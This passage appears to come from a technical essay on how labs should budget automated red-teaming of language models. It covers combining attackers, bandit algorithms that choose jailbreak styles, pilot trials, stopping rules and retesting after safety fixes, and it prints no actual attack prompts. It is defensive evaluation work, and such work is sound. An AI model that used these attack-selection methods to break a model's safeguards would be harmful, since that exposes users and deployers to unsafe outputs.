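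Littlewood and colleagues also had data from an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Some students read the code and others ran tests. In one program, the faults that were hard to find by reading tended to be easy to find by testing. One reader and one tester together would miss 17.9% of the faults in that program, compared with 25.3% for two readers and 32.9% for two testers. If reading and testing missed faults independently, the mixed pair would miss 21.7%. In the other program, faults that were hard to find by reading had a slight tendency to be hard to find by testing too, but the mixed pair still did better than two readers or two testers.

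Attackers that are language models also overlap partly in which requests they break. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested the rewriting attack PAIR with three different instruction templates on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. After three rounds, the templates had broken 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests separately and 88% together. If their successes were independent, they would have broken about 93% together, leaving six or seven requests unbroken instead of 12. After one round, the combined result was 48%, almost exactly as independence predicts. The overlap probably grew because the easy requests had already been broken and the rest were hard for every template. If A and B also left 1.8 times as many requests unbroken as independence predicts, they would break about 458, still 16 more than B alone.

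Reaching the 88% took up to nine target calls per request, however, compared with up to three for each template alone. With only three calls, one round of each template broke 48% of requests, while three rounds of a single template broke 59% on average and 69% with the best template. Splitting a very small budget across templates can therefore break fewer requests when an attack needs several rounds to work.

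A lab that spends a larger budget on only one attack will miss many failures. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested 11 attacks on models that process both images and text and are protected by a safety filter. The best single attack broke only 53% to 73% of what all 11 broke together.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for dividing a budget among many attacks before the search begins. The rule starts every attack at zero queries and repeatedly makes the increase that brings the largest gain per added query. It considers large increases as well as small ones, so it can select an attack that improves only after many queries. In tests on image classifiers, it gave some attacks only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because more queries rarely improved their results. An equal split would have wasted queries on those attacks. The same reasoning applies to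 attacker A, whose next 180 attempts per request would break fewer than 40 more requests.

### Moving effort during the search

A lab that divides its budget in advance has to rely on results from earlier models. It can instead shift its effort as results come in. The standard methods for this are called bandit algorithms, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying the others to learn more about them.

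Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, treat ten styles of attack, such as role play and slang, as the machines. They trained a separate attacker for each style and compared two ways of choosing among them. The ε-greedy rule uses the style with the best record so far 90% of the time and a random style the other 10%. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the style with the highest value of

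x̄ + √2 · √(ln t / n)

where x̄ is the style's average success rate, n is the number of times the program has tried it and t is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for styles with few trials. After 100 attempts, a style that has failed all four of its trials scores 1.52, while one that has succeeded in 45 of 50 scores 1.33. UCB would try the failing style again.

The table compares the success rates (in percent) of both rules with those of Atoxia, an attacker that was trained by reinforcement learning and doesn't adapt during the test.

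| Target | Atoxia, 1 / 10 attempts | ε-greedy, 1 / 10 attempts | UCB, 1 / 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.3 / 41.4 | 39.4 / 96.2 | 33.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.4 / 92.7 | 35.6 / 97.1 | 30.8 / 98.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6 / 88.3 | 31.2 / 94.2 | 24.0 / 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 / 82.4 | 36.6 / 85.6 | 29.8 / 93.3 |

On the three OpenAI models, Atoxia did better than both bandit rules with one attempt but worse with ten. Exploration reduced the bandits' early successes but led to more later. The test set probably had only 104 requests, so the gap between the two rules on GPT-4o mini is about two requests. Ziakas and colleagues also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and this kind of judge gave many false positives in the repeated-sampling test described earlier. Some of the gain at ten attempts may therefore come from replies wrongly counted as successes.

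They suggest that the styles the program favours reveal each model's weaknesses. The results don't support this well, because the two rules often favoured different styles. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy used slang most and UCB used historical scenarios most. The rules agreed on the most-used style for only one of four models. A rule that mostly repeats what has worked may settle on a style because of early luck. (The paper describes ε-greedy as favouring exploitation in one place and exploration in another. The definition and the results fit exploitation. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule spent 71% of its attempts on one style.)

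With ten styles, a program can try each one many times. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has far too many options for that, because its attacker combines one of about 50,500 harmful requests with one of about 13,300 tactics, for some 670 million combinations. In each trial, a small neural network scores 500 random combinations, the attacker uses the one with the highest score, and the network learns from the result. The scores include random noise, which is larger for unfamiliar combinations. A setting called λ scales this noise, so a higher λ means more exploration.

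The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Selection | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Trials per distinct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 11.6 |
| Exploring (λ = 1) | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 7.6 |
| Exploiting (λ = 0.01) | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 9.5 |

The exploiting setting produced almost three times as many successes as the exploring one but covered 20% fewer distinct requests. A lab that wants to know which harmful requests the model will answer should therefore explore more. The exploiting setting also produced twice as many working tactics, which may be more useful for building a training set. Neither column shows how many different repairs the failures would need. Zymet and colleagues grouped the exploring setting's successes by meaning and found 14 topics and nine families of tactics.

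A run against this target took 100 to 120 processor-hours, about as long as random selection. Training on one model also partly transferred to another. An exploiting network trained only on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama 3 70B, compared with 45.0% for one trained on Llama 3 70B itself and 8.8% for random selection.

Zymet and colleagues also report a 93.4% success rate on HarmBench against Llama 3 70B, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Reaching 93.4% took up to 150 attempts per request, after 10,000 training trials, and a lab would have to include those trials in any break-even calculation.

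### Can a small pilot pick the attacker?

A simpler plan is to give each attacker a short trial and spend the rest of the budget on the winner. Jones and colleagues tested this using their method of forecasting from the riskiest inputs. The goal was to find the single query most likely to produce a given harmful sentence. The queries could come from Claude 3.5 Haiku or from the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. At a tenfold price difference, for example, a budget that covered 50,000 Haiku queries would cover only 5,000 from Sonnet.

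The pilot consisted of 100 to 1,000 queries from each model. Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time. Random choice would be right 50% of the time, and always picking the more frequent winner, 54%. When one model's best query was more than 100 times as likely to succeed as the other's, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

The higher figure covers the cases where a wrong choice matters most, so the pilot is more useful than the 63% figure alone indicates. But a lab doesn't know beforehand whether it is in one of those cases, and even then the forecast picks the wrong model about one time in five. The forecasts also tended to be too high, and more so over longer extrapolations. The cheap model writes more queries for the same money, so its forecast has to extend further, which could bias the choice towards it.

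The pilot also costs money. At a tenfold price difference, 1,000 Sonnet queries cost as much as 10,000 Haiku queries, which was the entire main budget in the smallest settings. A lab should therefore use a pilot to drop an attacker that is clearly worse, and keep both attackers when their forecasts are close.

Committing to one attack after a pilot can also go badly wrong. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a test on Llama 3.1 70B in which the pilot requests suited a poor attack. That attack won the pilot but succeeded on only 5.1% of the remaining requests, while a bandit algorithm that saw the same requests in the same order reached 67.2%. The researchers had looked for an order that would mislead the pilot, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Randomizing the order of requests makes a misleading pilot less likely, and still trying other attacks afterward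 limits the damage.

### When should the search stop?

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as 200 attempts per request. It is easy to check, and it keeps a lab from stopping early when it likes the results so far. But a lab can use up its attempts on a weak attacker, near-copies of one prompt, or categories in which the model is already strong. Anyone who has seen an earlier budget curve can also set the limit just before the success rate starts to rise.

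With a fixed budget, a lab can also waste calls by continuing to test after the answer is clear. Pilditch's program stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, for example when the range of plausible success rates is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trials on ordinary benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned calls and changed the average score very little.

This works well for measuring an average but can fail for rare events. In a simple statistical model, about 80 runs without a failure are enough to make the range that narrow. To guard against this, Pilditch's program multiplies the width by five before it decides if the measured rate is below 1%. In the same model, it would then need about 420 clean runs, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would still have a 66% chance of not appearing. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard,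 although Pilditch tested it separately.

A second kind of rule ends the search when new failures become rare. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on the behaviour of AI agents, gives a version based on the 3/n bound. If the last 150 conversations contain no new failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one. According to the paper, the 95% is only approximate if the tester checks after every conversation, because the rule assumes that the tester chose the number of conversations in advance.

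Suppose new failures keep appearing on 1% of calls, and the lab stops after 300 calls in a row without one. Any given block of 300 calls has only a 5% chance of being clean. But if the lab checks after every call, it has a more than 90% chance of meeting a clean run of 300 somewhere in the first 5,000 calls and wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1%. A safer procedure is to pause after the clean run, then draw one fresh batch of a size chosen beforehand and base the claim on that batch alone.

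A lab can also lower the rate of new failures without finding more of them, either by using a broader grouping rule that counts new failures as old ones or by continuing with an attacker that repeats the same few prompts. To guard against this, the lab can set the grouping rule in advance and run a second attacker before stopping.

The third option is to match the budget of the attackers the lab expects. If a service cuts users off after 20 suspicious requests, for example, the lab might allow 20 attempts per test request. This ties the test to a real threat, but the lab has to guess the attackers' budget, and a low guess makes the test cheaper. Attackers can also share what works, so an attack that took one person a thousand attempts to find may be the first one another person tries. Attackers can also differ in strength even when they make the same number of attempts, as Anthropic's two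 attackers on Claude Opus 4.6 showed. A lab that uses this rule should test well above the expected number of attempts and report how the results change as attempts increase, so that readers can see what happens if the guess is wrong.

### Why does a fix need fresh tests?

However the lab decides when to stop searching, it should keep part of its budget for testing repairs. A repair makes earlier counts out of date. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* shows that it can also change which attacks work best. When the researchers added the safety filter Llama Guard to GPT-5.2, trying attacks in order of past success worked on only 19% of requests within five attempts, down from 77%. The top-ranked attack fell out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best.

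A lab that only repeated its old test would overestimate how much the filter protects. When a language model chose the order and also learned from results on earlier requests, the success rate with the filter was 34.6%, almost twice that of the fixed order. Without the filter, the same method reached 79.8%, barely more than the fixed order. Learning during the search therefore helped most after the defence had changed. Choosing the order took about 11,800 tokens per request, slightly more than the attacks themselves, although the program could reuse about 90% of those tokens from a cache.

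Fresh tests should include the original failures, to check that the repair works, new attacks that weren't used to make it, and harmless requests, to catch excessive refusals. By the 3/n rule, a lab needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that a new batch of attacks succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. Testing four rounds of repairs would take about 12,000. If the first search has used up the whole budget, the lab can still make the repairs but won't know how well they worked, so it should use a lower r_k when it calculates what that search was worth.
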